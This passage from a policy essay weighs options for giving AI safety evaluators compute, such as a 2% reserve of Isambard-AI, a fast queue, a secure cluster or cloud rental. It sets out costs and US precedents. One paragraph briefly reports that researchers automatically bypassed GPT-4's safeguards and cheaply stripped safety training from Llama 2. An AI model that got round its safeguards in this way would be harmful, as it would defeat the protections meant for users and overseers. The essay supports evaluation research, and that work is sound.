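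There is also no detailed proposal for a permanent fast queue for evaluators. The closest is the roadmap's principle that the government will use AIRR to respond quickly to crises, including "security scenarios". That could justify moving an urgent model test ahead of other work, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to priority.

The secure cluster has had more attention. Lennart Heim, who studies computing policy, proposed a trusted cluster for evaluating AI in March 2024. Bas and Acelas took up the idea later that year and thought the cluster would probably need a physically isolated building, chips that keep model weights encrypted during use, and an experienced security team.

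*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, recommends shared arrangements for secure access and a common vocabulary for how much an evaluator can see, from "black-box" (answers only) to "white-box" (the model's internals). The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information published in January 2026, lists theft of model weights and attacks by AI agents among the threats. The government wanted to help the UK develop and deploy models securely, but examiners could use the same technology.

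The roadmap also committed the government to buying cloud computing for AIRR, partly to cover surges in demand. Four Canadian projects joined AISI's Alignment Project in February 2026, each with C$165,000 for a year and "specialized compute resources" (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

### Why examiners might need their own share

Safety projects compete badly in calls that favour scientific discovery or economic growth. One of the roadmap's principles for allocating computing time is "Big bets over small wins", which disadvantages an examiner who needs only sixteen chips for three weeks.

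UKRI could fix part of this problem at no cost by listing AI safety as a subject in its next large call. That would be enough for most research on training methods, but not for a team that wants to examine a model released just after the deadline. Even a team that applied in advance would have to keep winning new awards to stay ready for new models.

Examiners with their own computing also depend less on developers' goodwill. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can underestimate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An examiner relying on a developer's free credit might have to stop before finding out what the model can do, whereas one with a reserve of chips could continue testing an open-weight model.

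### What 2% of Isambard-AI would provide

Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so a 2% reserve would be about 109 chips, or roughly 950,000 GPU hours a year. That is less than the 1.4 million hours in the largest single award of the AI Open Access call. The table shows alternative ways to use the whole reserve.

| Use | What the reserve could support |
|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter models on 16 chips each | 6 at once |
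| Three-week tests on 16 chips | About 100 a year |
| Training runs of 20,000 GPU hours | 47 a year |
| The experiment by Tice and colleagues, with three runs of each variant | Nearly 4 a year |

Six shared copies could serve many more than six teams. Bas and Acelas describe the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that gives researchers structured access to the internal activations of large models. A similar service at Bristol could keep popular open-weight models loaded, so that interpretability researchers wouldn't each have to install their own copy.

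The reserve would work better as a yearly budget of hours than as a fixed set of chips. A fixed set would amount to 27 whole nodes, and fully retraining a trillion-parameter model takes at least 42. If examiners could save up hours, they could run 42 nodes for 20 days using only 8% of the year's budget.

A reserve would still not be enough for some work. A training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would use about seven years of the reserve. A reserve also wouldn't provide the developers' consent and stronger security needed for closed models, or the isolation needed for testing dangerous agents.

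The same 2% of the EU's half of JUPITER would provide about 2 million GPU hours a year, enough to run fourteen models with a trillion parameters each at the same time.

### What happened when Americans tried it

The best-documented computing reserve for safety research belongs to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in the United States. The Center's *Compute Cluster* describes 256 Nvidia A100 chips that are free to use for research on machine learning safety, with a dedicated support team. The Center says that by the end of 2024 the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had been cited more than 4,000 times.

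At peak 16-bit speed, 256 A100s match about 80 H100s, so the cluster has less computing power than the 2% reserve would. It has about twice as much fast memory as the reserve would, because each A100 has 80 GB. Its users found a way to automatically bypass the safeguards on GPT-4 and other models. They also showed that most of the safety training could be stripped from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Some of the 109 papers would surely have appeared without the cluster, but the record is still good evidence that a cluster of this size can support a whole research community.

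The US government tried a themed call instead. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot gives researchers time on public and donated computers, and its first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including testing and interpretability. Applicants wrote no more than three pages and had up to six months to finish their projects. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six resources had the computing power of about 5,000 H100s, though only part of their time was available.

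The pilot announced 35 projects in May 2024, of which 27 used machines funded by the National Science Foundation, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that the projects ranged from language model safety to identifying agricultural pests. The rules allowed other subjects to get time as a second priority. A themed call is therefore easy to set up but doesn't guarantee safety researchers any particular number of hours.

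### Would the chips stand idle?

Demand for safety testing comes in bursts, so chips reserved for it can sit idle between model releases when cancer researchers could be using them. However, the American cluster has had more demand than it can meet. The Center for AI Safety now accepts new outside users only if they have a safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Its application form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, cites limited capacity and says it is closed to new applicants.

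Bristol could also lend out unused chips. Other researchers could use them for jobs that save their progress regularly, and the system would stop those jobs when an examiner needed the chips. UKRI already plans for something similar with its Turing AI fellows, who get advance notice and help with rescheduling if higher-priority work disrupts theirs.

Deciding what counts as safety research would be harder. Gan points out that safety research and capability research are difficult to tell apart, and that legitimate safety work can make models more capable. If the reserve were generous, many applicants would describe their work as safety research to qualify. A narrow definition would help, such as one limited to projects that test a model's dangerous abilities, its safeguards or the methods used to monitor it. UKRI could publish the title and computing hours of each project, except for confidential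 tests, so that outsiders could check whether the projects fit the definition.

### Why not just rent?

Renting is probably better for an occasional test. Sixteen H100s for three weeks would cost $16,000 to $32,000 at $2 to $4 per GPU per hour, which many research grants could cover. A customer with an account can often start the same day.

A reserve makes more sense for steady use. Isambard-AI costs over £300 million, including five or six years of electricity and staff, so reserving 2% of it costs at least £1 million to £1.2 million a year. That is just over £1 per GPU hour if the chips are always busy, or about $1.50 if a pound is worth $1.30. At those prices, the reserve is cheaper than the cloud only if examiners, or the people borrowing their chips, use it at least 40% to 75% of the time.

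Public bodies also take longer than private customers to rent computing. The government closed its *Cloud access call* on 24 July 2026 and expected to set up the winners' projects in August. A standing contract that examiners could draw on at any time would avoid most of this delay.

Cloud companies often have a stake in AI developers, too. BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that Amazon Web Services helps fund the Alignment Project, to which the partners had committed C$29 million by the time Canada joined. Amazon, which owns Amazon Web Services, is also a major investor in Anthropic, so a researcher whose results embarrass Anthropic might reasonably prefer not to depend on Amazon for future computing.

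### Are chips the real shortage?

The more serious objection is that examiners lack skilled staff and access to models more than they lack chips. In early comments on the plans for NAIRR, the research organisation GovAI predicted that developers would offer many important models only through APIs, so researchers would need more than computing.

That prediction was right about the leading American companies. But a reserve could support training experiments and tests of open-weight models, neither of which needs a developer's permission. A reserve's value for testing therefore depends heavily on companies such as Moonshot AI continuing to release their weights. If they stopped, examiners could still use the reserve for training experiments, but they would learn much less about the newest models.

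Chips alone won't fix the shortage of staff. The American cluster's support team is probably part of the reason so many researchers could use it. Adding two or three engineers to the 2% reserve, at perhaps £100,000 each with overheads, would raise its cost by about a quarter. AI Security Institute staff have released optstop, an open-source tool for deciding when an evaluation has run long enough, which should help small teams make their computing hours last.

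### Comparing the four designs

| Design | Cost | Speed | Independence from AI companies | Confidential weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% reserve | At least £1 million a year | Same day for approved users | High, with open-weight models | No, as Isambard-AI stands |
| Fast queue | Very little, but other users wait longer | Hours, for users who already have an award | High, with open-weight models | No, as Isambard-AI stands |
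| Secure cluster | Probably the highest, with no published price | Slow to build, then quick for models already there | Low, because developers must agree to provide weights | Yes, if its security satisfies them |
| Cloud | $1.9–3.8 million for the same hours as the reserve | Same day with a contract, weeks without one | Depends on who owns the cloud | Possibly, if the developer already uses that cloud |

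The secure cluster is the only design built for closed weights, and some evidence suggests it could work. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3, a closed model, was running on Venado, a US government supercomputer. Venado uses the same GH200 chips as Isambard-AI and had moved to a classified network earlier that year.

Researchers use o3 on Venado for national security science, not to examine the model. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement in advance and set it up with Microsoft, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. A developer may be much less willing to agree if researchers want to find faults in its product. The UK or the EU would be wise to get at least one developer's written agreement before paying for a building.

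A fast queue is the easiest first step. UKRI can already pause projects to make room for urgent work, and Bristol keeps up to a tenth of Isambard-AI, or 540 chips, free to prevent long waits. A test on 16 chips would therefore rarely have to interrupt other work. UKRI would need to give standing awards to a short list of evaluators and define which tests count as urgent.

The reserve could then be tried for one year. If examiners used less than half of it, UKRI could cut it to 1%, which would still be enough to run three models of a trillion parameters each at the same time.
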